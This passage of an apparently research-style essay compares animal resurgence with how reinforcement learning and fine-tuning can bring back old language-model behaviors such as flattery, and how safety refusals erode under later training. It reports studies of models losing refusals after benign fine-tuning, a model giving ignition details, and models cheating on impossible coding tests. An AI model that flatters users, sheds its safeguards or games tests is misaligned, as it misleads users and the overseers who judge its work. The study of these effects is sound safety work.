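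*Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) argues that most reinforcement learning is more like evolution than like operant conditioning, the kind of learning that B. F. Skinner studied in rats and pigeons. Operant conditioning can take only a few trials, while most reinforcement learning takes a huge number and produces behavior that often fails when the environment changes slightly. The comparison with evolution fits changes to a language model's weights better than changes within a conversation, where a few examples in the prompt can be enough to change how the model answers.

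The breeding comparison is also flawed, because breeders choose among many animals, whereas the policy-gradient rule changes one model directly and uses its bad outputs as well as its good ones. This makes training closer to what happens in a single animal than the post suggests. But the post is right that a language model normally has no access to its reward. That seems enough to rule out the simplest version of the comparison with resurgence, in which a finished model returns to old behavior because its rewards have stopped.

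It doesn't settle what happens if training continues. An old behavior could return just because of how the algorithm updates its numbers, without the learner wanting anything. None of these writers calculates whether it would. The three calculations below are original and apply common learning rules to made-up situations.

### A learner that updates only what it tries

Some reinforcement learning systems estimate the value of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. After trying action $a$ and getting reward $r$, such a learner updates its estimate as follows:

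$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \alpha(r - Q_a)$$

Here $Q_a$ is the estimate and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The estimates for all the other actions stay as they were.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that the old action has an estimate of 1 when its reward stops. Each unrewarded try lowers the estimate by a tenth, so after ten tries it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The learner then discovers a replacement through an occasional random choice. The replacement earns 1 every time, its estimate climbs to about 1, and the learner stops trying the old action. The old action's estimate stays at about 0.35 until the learner tries it again.

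When the replacement is no longer rewarded, its estimate also falls by a tenth with each try. After ten tries it equals the old action's, and after the eleventh it is lower. The learner goes back to the old action, then alternates between the two as both estimates fall. An action that has never been rewarded has an estimate of zero, so the learner chooses it only at random.

This looks a lot like Epstein's pigeon suddenly switching from the center key to the right one. In the earlier exponential-average example, the animal updated both estimates after every session. Here the untried action keeps its value, which is a numerical version of Leitenberg's response prevention.

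It also has the same weakness. At this learning rate, the old lever would have had practically no value left for the rats that made 597 unrewarded presses in one session. For the lever to keep 30% of its value after that many presses, the learning rate would have to be about 0.002.

If each try of the old action earns a penalty of −1 instead of 0, this learner's estimate for that action falls below zero after seven tries and reaches −0.30 after ten. When the replacement's reward ends, the estimate for the replacement falls toward zero but never below it. The learner therefore returns to the old action only through a random try, and without one it can't detect that the penalty has ended. For this kind of learner, foodforthought's warning about unrewarded behavior is right if training continues, and a prohibition lasts longer than a replacement.

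### A learner with nothing to learn from

Language models usually learn by policy gradients, which don't require an estimate of each action's value. Without a baseline, the score $\Psi$ is the reward. If neither the old behavior nor the replacement is rewarded, every score is zero and the weights don't change. A model that flatters users 6% of the time when the rewards stop will still do so at the same rate after a million unrewarded answers.

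But this learner doesn't undergo extinction either, unlike Leitenberg's animals, which stopped responding even without a replacement behavior. If flattery once earned a reward and now earns nothing, the model will go on flattering people at the same rate. Flattery declines only when another answer earns a reward, because the probabilities of all the answers have to add up to 1.

The result is the same if the baseline is the average reward of the model's other answers to the same prompt. When every answer earns zero, the average is also zero, and so is every score.

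A baseline that follows rewards more slowly doesn't give the policy a tendency to return to the old response, even though every answer scores negatively when the rewards stop. Suppose the baseline is still 1 at that point, and the model gives the replacement 94% of the time and the old response 6%. Every answer then scores −1. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable number for each response, each replacement answer lowers the replacement's number by 0.06, and each old response raises it by 0.94. In a hundred answers, the 94 small decreases add up to 5.64, and so do the six large increases, so they cancel. Lambert notes that a baseline of this kind doesn't change the expected update. The policy may still drift by chance, particularly if each update uses few answers.

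These results also matter for foodforthought's advice to wean an animal off rewards gradually. Rats learned something useful from sessions in which neither lever produced food, but a policy-gradient learner learns nothing from a batch without rewards if it has no baseline or uses the average reward of its current answers as the baseline.

A real language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training on an unrelated task could bring back an old behavior as a side effect, even if the updates for the behavior itself are zero.

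### A pull toward the starting point

The result changes when developers penalize a model for moving away from its reference model. They then maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The first term is the average reward under the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as the two move apart, and $\beta$ sets how much this costs. The best policy is

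$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve it, so $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ must be the same for every output. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that no other policy does as well, and notes that physicists and control theorists had the same formula long before language model researchers rediscovered it.

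Suppose the reference model gives the old response 70% of the time, the replacement 20% and something else 10%, and that $\beta$ is 0.25. A reward of 1 then multiplies an output's weight in the formula by $e^4$, or about 55, and a penalty of 1 divides it by the same number.

| Training signal | Old response | Replacement | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Replacement earns 1 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
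| Old response earns −1 | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Neither signal any longer | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Training doesn't push the replacement to 100%, because the last few percent would add more to the penalty for distance from the reference model than to the reward. A model that always gave the replacement would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 0.40, for a total of about 0.60. At 93%, the reward is 0.93 and the penalty is about 0.32, for a slightly higher total of about 0.61.

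While the signals last, the penalty reduces the old response a little more than the reward does, but it also triples the share of responses that are neither the old one nor its replacement. Only differences in reward matter here, so subtracting 1 from the old response's reward has the same effect as adding 1 to the reward for every other response. This could be a serious drawback if those other responses include a worse fault than flattery. The penalty doesn't distinguish between the replacement and anything else the model might do, which gives some support to Turner's preference for positive training, though for a simpler reason than Turner's.

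If training then continues to the new optimum with neither signal, the old response returns to 70% in both cases. Longer training in Phase 2 doesn't help, because once the model reaches 6% it stays there. A larger reward doesn't help either, since a reward of 2 would reduce the old response to 0.1% but it would still return to 70%. Making the reward less frequent only weakens the suppression. If the replacement earns a reward half the time, at random, the old response stays at 31%.

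This is only partly like resurgence. Removing the reward for the replacement brings the old response back, but so does ending a penalty, even if there was never a reward. When the reward ends, the old response and the other responses all rise by a factor of nearly 12, whereas in rats and pigeons the return is usually specific to the old response. The model is moving back toward everything the reference model did, including its good behavior.

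The full return also depends on conditions that may be uncommon. Developers have little reason to keep training with no reward. They could reward something unrelated, such as correct mathematics, and keep the old reference model. If that training also included other prompts, the penalty would pull the model's answers to them back toward flattery. But as Lambert notes, the reference model can also be a checkpoint (a saved copy) from earlier reinforcement learning. If it was saved at the end of Phase 2, the penalty pulls toward 6% flattery rather than 70%.

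According to Lambert, most training on human preferences still uses a KL penalty as of 2026, but many developers turn it off when they train models to reason. Without it, this particular pull toward the old response disappears.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring the model's distance from the policy that produced the latest training data, which removes the need for a separate reference model. The method is meant to train agents efficiently when that data comes from slightly outdated copies of the model, but it would also affect how old behaviors return. If the model reached the optimum in each round and then produced the data for the next, three rounds of rewarding the replacement would reduce the old response from 70% to 6%, then 0.1%, then 0.002%. With no reward in the fourth round, the best policy would be the one that had just produced the data, so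 the old response would stay at 0.002%.

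## Whether trained AI systems go back to earlier behavior

Language models often go back to earlier behavior after further training. But in most experiments that found this, the further training included examples of the earlier behavior, which is like giving a rat food again for pressing the old lever. Nobody seems to have published a test that rewards a neural network, the kind of program behind language models, for one behavior, then for a replacement, and then for neither.

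At least three causes could bring back the flattery in the earlier example:

- New training data could make flattery more likely, either because the data contain it or because they teach a style that goes with it.
- A penalty for distance from the reference model could pull the model back toward its old answers.
- Polite disagreement could stop earning reward, and this loss could by itself bring flattery back. Only this would be resurgence.

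A graph of flattery over time might look the same whether the cause is new training data, a penalty for departing from a reference model, or resurgence, but each cause has different effects on other behaviors. New data can increase any behavior, including one the model never had. The penalty pulls the model back toward everything the reference model did, and the pull disappears if developers turn the penalty off. Resurgence should depend on the replacement behavior losing its reward, and it should increase the old behavior more than a behavior that was never rewarded.

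### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that a model resists moving away from what it learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, and rebounds toward it when later fine-tuning disturbs it. They called this general tendency elasticity.

Ji and colleagues start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely text short codes. Training on several datasets is then like designing one code for all of them, and a code of limited size saves the most space by suiting the largest dataset. Suppose the pretraining data are $k$ times as large as the fine-tuning data. They derive that when a small third dataset is added, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data worsens on the order of $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end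 to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

The proof assumes that the data follows a particular kind of statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it were trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes later and usually without the pretraining data. In the theorem, the model's fit to both older datasets gets worse, though its fit to the fine-tuning data worsens faster. The theorem therefore describes unequal forgetting more than a return to pretraining.

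To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning and collected each copy's answers to the same prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss, a measure of prediction error, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, by 0.0002 to about 0.1. This is consistent with resistance, but the earlier copies may just have written more predictable answers, which would be easier for any model to learn.

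To test rebound, researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models first trained on more positive reviews or safe answers initially deteriorated faster, then more slowly. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in copies with more pretraining.

Pretraining here resembles Phase 1 and the positive fine-tuning resembles Phase 2, but the last stage taught the opposite behavior directly. The experiment had no group that got the same amount of neutral training instead, so we can't tell how much of the decline was a return to earlier behavior and how much was ordinary learning from the new examples. The models with the most positive training also started higher, so they had more room to decline.

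### What the rebound force does

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, worked out how the chance of a desirable answer changes with each step of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They divide the change into a driving force, which comes from the new examples, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current answers. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token (a short piece of text) and training on one answer has no special spillover to others. The formula is then

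$$\Delta S = \eta\,\pi^+\pi^-\left[(\tilde{\pi}^+ - \tilde{\pi}^-)\cdot p \;-\; \pi^+\sum_i(\tilde{\pi}^+_i)^2 \;+\; \pi^-\sum_i(\tilde{\pi}^-_i)^2\right]$$

- $\Delta S$ is the change in the chance of a desirable answer, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.
- $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the current chances of a desirable and an undesirable answer.
- $\tilde{\pi}^+$ lists how likely each particular answer is, given that the answer is desirable. $\tilde{\pi}^-$ does the same for undesirable answers.
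- $p$ lists how common each answer is in the new training data.

The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which is positive if the new examples look more like the model's desirable answers than its undesirable ones. The other two terms are the rebound force. Each sum of squares measures how narrow the model's range of desirable or undesirable answers is. It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer of that kind, and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

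Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If it refuses in ten equally likely ways, the force is only −0.08. Training on data that resemble none of these answers would therefore weaken the single refusal about eleven times as fast as the varied ones, because each training step takes probability away from the model's current answers, and a single very likely answer loses the most.

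The rebound force in this formula pushes against whatever the model currently does most. Despite its name, it doesn't pull the model back toward its pretrained state, which doesn't appear in the formula. In the example with one refusal, the force would become zero when the model was safe 9% of the time, however safe it had been before fine-tuning. If the new data exactly match the model's current answers, the driving force is +0.89 and nothing changes. So the formula mainly describes new data displacing a behavior. In a real model, training on one answer also affects similar ones, and earlier training could influence the result through those similarities.

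The formula doesn't predict that an old behavior will return when reward merely stops. In the more general version, a change requires some training signal, and a policy-gradient learner gets none when all its answers score zero.

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, using versions without later safety training where these existed. They first used the Alpaca dataset to teach all the models to follow instructions. In the main safety experiment, they then trained the models on 8,192 safe answers, followed by 8,192 unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the safe training had lasted. Bad behavior was just as unstable, and models that had learned to give harmful advice largely stopped after a few steps of training on good advice.

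As in Ji's experiments, the last stage trained the opposite behavior. A further experiment came closer to Phase 3. Each model first learned to refuse harmful requests by training on one of four sets of answers: a single fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, ordinary safe answers written by another model, or those answers rewritten in ten styles. Some of the models then trained on Alpaca, a dataset that has little to do with safety. Safety declined faster in models that had trained on the narrower sets, as the formula predicts, even when the comparison started from the same level of safety.

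But Alpaca wasn't neutral for these models. They had already trained on it before learning to refuse, so training on it again was partly a return to Phase 1. A model that has learned only one refusal may also refuse harmless requests, and training on Alpaca would correct this directly. A better control would use harmless data that the models hadn't seen, with and without some refusals mixed in.

### Relearning is faster

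The third stage of the main experiments gives stronger evidence that earlier training has a lasting effect. After the reverse training had returned a model's behavior to its starting level, Huang and colleagues trained it again on the first set of examples. Models trained longer on those examples the first time relearned the behavior faster. This held for safe answers, harmful advice and both positive and negative film reviews.

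The trace was measurable before relearning began. In Gemma-2-2B, the original model gave each token of the safe answers a typical probability of about 25%. After safe training was reversed, this probability was about 32% for models that had received 128 steps of it and 35% for those that had received 1,024, although all of them behaved about as safely as the original. The pattern was similar for film reviews but noisier for harmful advice.

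A small network in *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) relearned an extinguished association faster than it had first learned it. Similarly, rats in Bouton's laboratory resumed lever pressing faster than they had first learned it once pressing earned food again. These are cases of reacquisition, not resurgence, because the training supports the old behavior again.

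It is less clear what the trace consists of. The safe answers all came from Qwen3-8B, so some of the head start could be familiarity with that model's style. A comparison group first trained for equally long on unrelated answers in the same style would help show how much. In any case, a model can pass a behavioral test and still quickly relearn something harmful, so Huang and colleagues advise against checking alignment by behavior alone.

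### Harmless training

If AI systems have a general tendency to return to earlier behavior, harmless training should also trigger it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that whether this happens depends on which harmless examples a model learns from. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Some copies got the examples that required the largest changes to the weights, others got examples that required moderate changes, and others got a random selection.

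The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and each fine-tuned model's distance from its pretrained version, measured by KL divergence.

| Training examples | Successful requests, Qwen | Distance, Qwen | Successful requests, Llama | Distance, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | | 3.2% | |
| Moderate changes | 5.8% | 0.18 | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 9.8% | 0.55 |
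| Largest changes | 18.4% | 0.14 | 15.1% | 0.51 |

The examples that did the most damage also left the models closest to their pretrained versions. Bach and colleagues see this as support for elasticity. But these examples tended to be questions with very short answers, where a safety-trained model would have written much more. Training on them probably taught the models a terse style more like that of the pretrained versions, and the models lost some of their refusals in the process.

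This matches Phase 3 more closely than training on unsafe answers does, because the new examples rewarded neither refusing nor helping with harm. There was no control group that got the same examples while training on refusals continued. Even so, a threefold difference between sets of equal size is hard to attribute to the end of refusal training alone, since that training ended for all of them.

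A much longer test found no return to earlier behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of some models' pretraining data consisted of invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. On questions that offered one good and one bad action, the ordinary model chose the bad one 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the invented documents. On questions with no matching documents, the figures were 40% and 6%.

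All the models then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the other model chose it 9% of the time. The influence of pretraining therefore lasted through fine-tuning, which fits the resistance part of elasticity.

The prediction that models would rebound held up less well. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models generally stayed at the level they had reached after fine-tuning rather than reverting to their pretraining level. On Ji's argument, the effects of fine-tuning should have been fragile, because pretraining had used about 550 billion tokens and the main round of fine-tuning about 4 billion, a ratio $k$ of nearly 140.

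These three stages match the order of a resurgence experiment fairly well, but the second was a weak version of Phase 2. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse and offensive content, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. Fine-tuning had changed some models' answers so little that there was hardly anything to reverse. The further training also included multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test, which may have helped keep the answers stable. A stronger test would first train a replacement that sharply reduced the bad choices. It would also need several separately trained copies of each model, which Tice and colleagues couldn't afford.

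### An agent that abandoned a card

*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement that was very slow to go back to something that used to work. The agent, SpireZero, plays the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, whose developers change the rules every few weeks. One update weakened a card called *Forgotten Ritual*. The card had always provided energy for playing other cards, but after the update it did so only if the player had removed another card from the fight that turn.

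Before the update, the agent took the card three out of every four times it could. As training continued under the new rule, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. The agent recovered its win rate within a few hours by playing differently. Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule. The agent was offered the card 156 times and never took it. With further training, it still left the card unused for about 200 million decisions, and it needed 400 to 500 million to return to about half its former rate.

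The agent learns only from what it tries, so it couldn't discover that the card had improved. Its preference for the card began to recover only because the game occasionally put a copy in its hand. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated agents. Some kept an overcautious or short-sighted policy after the researchers removed its cause. The policy still earned enough reward that these agents never revisited the situations that would have corrected it.

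SpireZero had to produce its own examples of the old behavior, whereas the researchers supplied them in Huang's experiments, which is probably why relearning was faster there. Wang and colleagues also sped up learning by supplying experience. They made an agent take every card from a related family in half of its training games, and it then began choosing those cards in its other games. A similar lack of experience may explain why the punished rats in Bouton's laboratory were slow to resume pressing.

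Weakening the card while other cards kept winning games is much like Phase 2 of a resurgence experiment. But restoring the card's original rule tests reacquisition, and the agent's other cards never stopped working. The study therefore lacks the most important condition for resurgence, a group whose new strategy also fails. Without that failure, the agent had no reason to try the old card. The agent also trained without a penalty for differing from a frozen earlier model, so no such penalty pushed it toward its earlier behavior.

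### The closest tests so far

Researchers have run the full three-phase experiment on simulated learners, but not on neural networks. *Modeling resurgence with an evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics* (Falligant, Klapes and Hagopian, 2022) used artificial organisms whose possible behaviors compete, reproduce and mutate, with reward determining which ones have offspring. The organisms earned reward for one behavior and then for another. When the researchers reduced the second reward, the first behavior returned, and more so after larger cuts, as in rats. In a later study, *Examining Resurgence and Repetition with the Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics*, 30 such organisms went through the procedure repeatedly, and the old behavior returned in 156 of 180 rounds.

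These results show that resurgence doesn't require an animal, or anything that notices a loss. But when reward no longer favors particular behaviors, reproduction and mutation would probably make behavior more varied. Comparing the old behavior with a third one that had never earned reward would show whether the return was specific to the old behavior.

The closest result for neural networks is about renewal, in which a change of surroundings brings back an old behavior. Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, trained a network to find a reward in the left arm of a simulated maze under white light. After 200 trials, the light turned blue and the reward disappeared, and the network's habit of going straight to the left arm quickly faded. When the white light came back, still with no reward, the habit returned and then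 faded slowly. In a comparison where the light stayed white throughout, the habit did not return. The network had therefore kept a behavior it no longer showed, but the experiment did not test resurgence because the network never had a replacement behavior.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated agent that first earned reward for pressing a lever. For the next 750 trials, pressing earned nothing and a second action, called leisure, earned more than before. The researchers measured lever pressing at the end of this stage but did not go on to remove the reward for leisure, which would have been the start of a resurgence test.

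### What a direct test would need

Suppose a language model answers simple questions with a list, a table or a paragraph. It should start out using each format about a third of the time. In Phase 1 only lists earn reward, in Phase 2 only tables do, and in Phase 3 nothing does, although training continues. Paragraphs never earn reward, so they are the control response. The format rewarded in Phase 1 should vary across copies of the model, in case lists are just easier to go back to.

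The main comparison group would keep earning reward for tables throughout Phase 3. This would separate the loss of reward from the effects of more training, much as Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues separated the loss of a working key from the passage of time. Another group would skip Phase 1. If lists returned just as much in that group, the Phase 1 reward for lists couldn't be the reason.

Other groups would separate the three causes, as the table shows.

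| Condition in Phase 3 | If new data are the cause | If the reference model is the cause | If it is resurgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, no reference model | No return | No return | Lists rise more than paragraphs |
| No reward, reference saved before Phase 1 | No return | Lists and paragraphs rise about equally | Lists rise more than paragraphs |
| No reward, reference saved after Phase 1 | No return | Lists rise more than paragraphs | Lists rise more than paragraphs |
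| Tables still rewarded, unrelated training added | Depends on the new data | Little or no return | No return |

A reference model saved after Phase 1 would produce something that looks much like resurgence, so the first row is the cleanest test. The earlier calculation suggests that a policy-gradient learner will show no return there. Some algorithms, including SpireZero's, also reward variety itself, which would make both lists and paragraphs more common once nothing else earned reward. Researchers should also include a learner that keeps separate value estimates for its actions, to check that the procedure can detect a return, since the calculation predicts that this learner will return to its earlier behavior.

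An on/off group, in which tables are rewarded only in alternate blocks of Phase 2, would test whether practice without reward helps. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* provides a model for such groups, including unrewarded periods of different lengths.

Each condition would need perhaps ten separately trained copies. Ten thousand answers from one copy would measure that copy precisely but wouldn't show whether other copies behave the same way, just as ten thousand lever presses from one rat wouldn't show how other rats behave. The researchers should also decide before they start how many answers to count, because picking the worst stretch afterwards would exaggerate any return of the old behavior, as it may have done in the clinical studies.

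An experiment that takes less compute could test an agent whose weights stay fixed, like the one in the earlier file-editing example. The agent would have three tools and see after each attempt whether the tool had worked. Only the first tool would work for thirty tasks, then only the second, and then none. The third would never work. Going back to the first tool would often be sensible, since a tool that once worked is more likely to work again than one that never has. It would be a safety problem only if the agent was supposed to have given up the old tool, such as a way around a security check.

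## Rewarding a replacement or penalizing the fault in AI training

Until someone runs such a test, developers who want a replacement to last have to go by what rewards and penalties do during training. A reward makes one answer more likely, while a penalty makes one less likely and shifts most of the freed probability to the answers that were already most likely.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive this from a simple policy-gradient rule. A model gives each possible answer a raw score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi$. If each answer is a single token, and the model produces answer $y$ and gets a reward $R$ of +1 or −1, the scores change by

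$$\Delta z_y \propto R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto -R\,\pi_y\pi_v \quad \text{for every other answer } v$$

A penalty sets $R$ to −1, which lowers the score of $y$ and raises the score of every other answer in proportion to how likely that answer already was.

Suppose a model flatters users 70% of the time, insults them 20% of the time and disagrees politely 10% of the time. The table shows what happens if developers apply the rule in small steps until flattery falls to 6%.

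| Training | Flattery | Insults | Polite disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Reward for polite disagreement | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Penalty for flattery | 6% | 81% | 13% |

Insults start out twice as common as polite disagreement and end up six times as common after the penalty. If the model had instead started with 20% polite disagreement and 10% insults, the same penalty would have raised polite disagreement to 81%, so a penalty works well when the model's second most common response is a good one.

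### Training on penalties alone

In mathematics, a model's second choice is often good. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. They trained one copy only by rewarding its correct answers and another only by penalizing its wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each copy solved within 1 try and within 256 tries. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems, and GRPO is a common training method that uses both rewards and penalties.

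| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Penalties, with rewards a tenth as strong | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model trained only with penalties for wrong answers did nearly as well on its first try as one trained with both penalties and rewards. When given many tries, a model trained only with rewards did worse than it had before training, because rewarding one solution makes all the others less likely, including other correct ones. The AIME results are less solid than they look because the test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

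The untrained model could already solve 97% of the MATH problems given enough tries, so the probability that penalties took away from wrong answers could shift to correct ones. Even so, penalties alone began to make the model worse after hundreds of training steps. Adding the weak reward prevented this.

Other models did less well with a single signal. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that using both signals usually worked best. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with penalties alone and eventually produced garbled text, because training kept moving probability away from likely tokens and partly onto irrelevant ones. The same model learned to guess answers without working them out when it was trained with rewards alone.

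A more recent method applies penalties only where the model has a plausible alternative. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, while one that passes may still be wrong. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the method penalized the failures in proportion to how many programs passed. If 4 passed, the penalty had a quarter of its full strength, and if none passed, there was no penalty.

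On one set of programming problems, the penalty method raised the share that Qwen3-4B solved in 512 tries from 51% to 67%, while GRPO lowered it to 49%. But with a single try, GRPO raised the share from 25% to 37%, and the penalty method raised it only to 27%. Most people ask a chatbot a question once, so they would be better off with the model trained on rewards.

These three studies measured accuracy during training or right after it, so they don't show whether the wrong answers come back later. They also penalized a huge variety of mistakes, whereas a developer trying to stop flattery wants to remove one kind of answer and may care a lot about what replaces it.

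### Likelihood displacement

Developers often combine the two signals by training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. This doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more likely. If its probability falls from 50% to 10% while the rejected answer's falls from 25% to 1%, the ratio rises from 2 to 10. This lowers the DPO loss, although the model now gives some other answer 89% of the time.

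Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred answer's probability. In one experiment, they trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" in response to a single statement. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

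The cause lies partly in how a model represents words. Each token has a list of numbers. Subtracting the rejected token's list from the preferred token's gives a direction, and training on the pair favors tokens whose lists point in that direction. In a made-up example, the first number stands for denial and the second for emphasis, so that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (0, −1). The denial they share cancels out, so training pushes only away from emphasis. Multiplying each token's numbers by the matching numbers in the difference and adding the results gives 0 for "No", −1 for "Never" and 0.5 for "Yes", so "Yes" gains the most.

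The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each request, and they trained it toward the better one, always preferring a refusal to a non-refusal. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers had been refusals, so training mostly pushed the model away from one refusal and toward another. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike, by a measure based on the model's internal representations, the refusal rate rose.

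A developer who rewards helpful refusals and penalizes curt ones could end up with a model that refuses less. To avoid this, the replacement needs to be clearly different from the penalized behavior.

Researchers are still working out the causes of displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to how these methods handle answers that aren't in the training data, and notes that no single explanation fits all such methods. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a modified loss that reduced displacement, mostly in tests on one model and one dataset. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are right and displaced probability can easily shift to a wrong one.

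Displacement also occurs outside training on pairs. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports it in agents trained by reinforcement to search for information. In one failed attempt, the agent's reasoning began with very unlikely words and continued into a long stretch of nonsense. Long, improbable failures like this produce large penalties on many tokens, which can outweigh what the agent learns from its correct answers.

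### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI replaced one trained behavior with another on a large scale. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily this approach broke down. OpenAI's o3 model gave full electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when a user asked for them, but refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more suspicious.

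The new training rewards the best safe answer, such as general safety information or a refusal that suggests alternatives. One grader scores safety and another scores helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. For example, dangerous instructions might earn 0 × 1, a bare refusal 1 × 0.1 and a refusal with useful alternatives 1 × 0.6. If the model gives each answer equally often and the average reward is subtracted as a baseline, the results are about −0.23, −0.13 and +0.37. The training therefore penalizes bare refusals as well as dangerous answers.

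Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with the old method and one with the new, and compared their answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method improved safety on requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and kept it about the same on others. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. But human reviewers, who used their own judgment, also found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the old model's.

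This is good evidence that the new replacement is better than the old one. It doesn't show whether rewards work better than penalties, because both models learned from rewards and penalties. Yuan and colleagues also didn't report testing whether the safe completions survive further training. These completions might last longer than bare refusals, which would be fairly easy to check. Under the formula from Huang and colleagues, unrelated training would weaken them more slowly because they are more varied.

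Other developers are also training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this growing body of work and proposes a way to add both while keeping the refusal itself.

### A way to decline an impossible task

A model that can't complete a task honestly may cheat, so some researchers have tried giving it a better alternative. They use programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. In one task from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the model must write a program that recognizes palindromes and ignores punctuation, but one test requires the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama", so a correct program can't pass every test.

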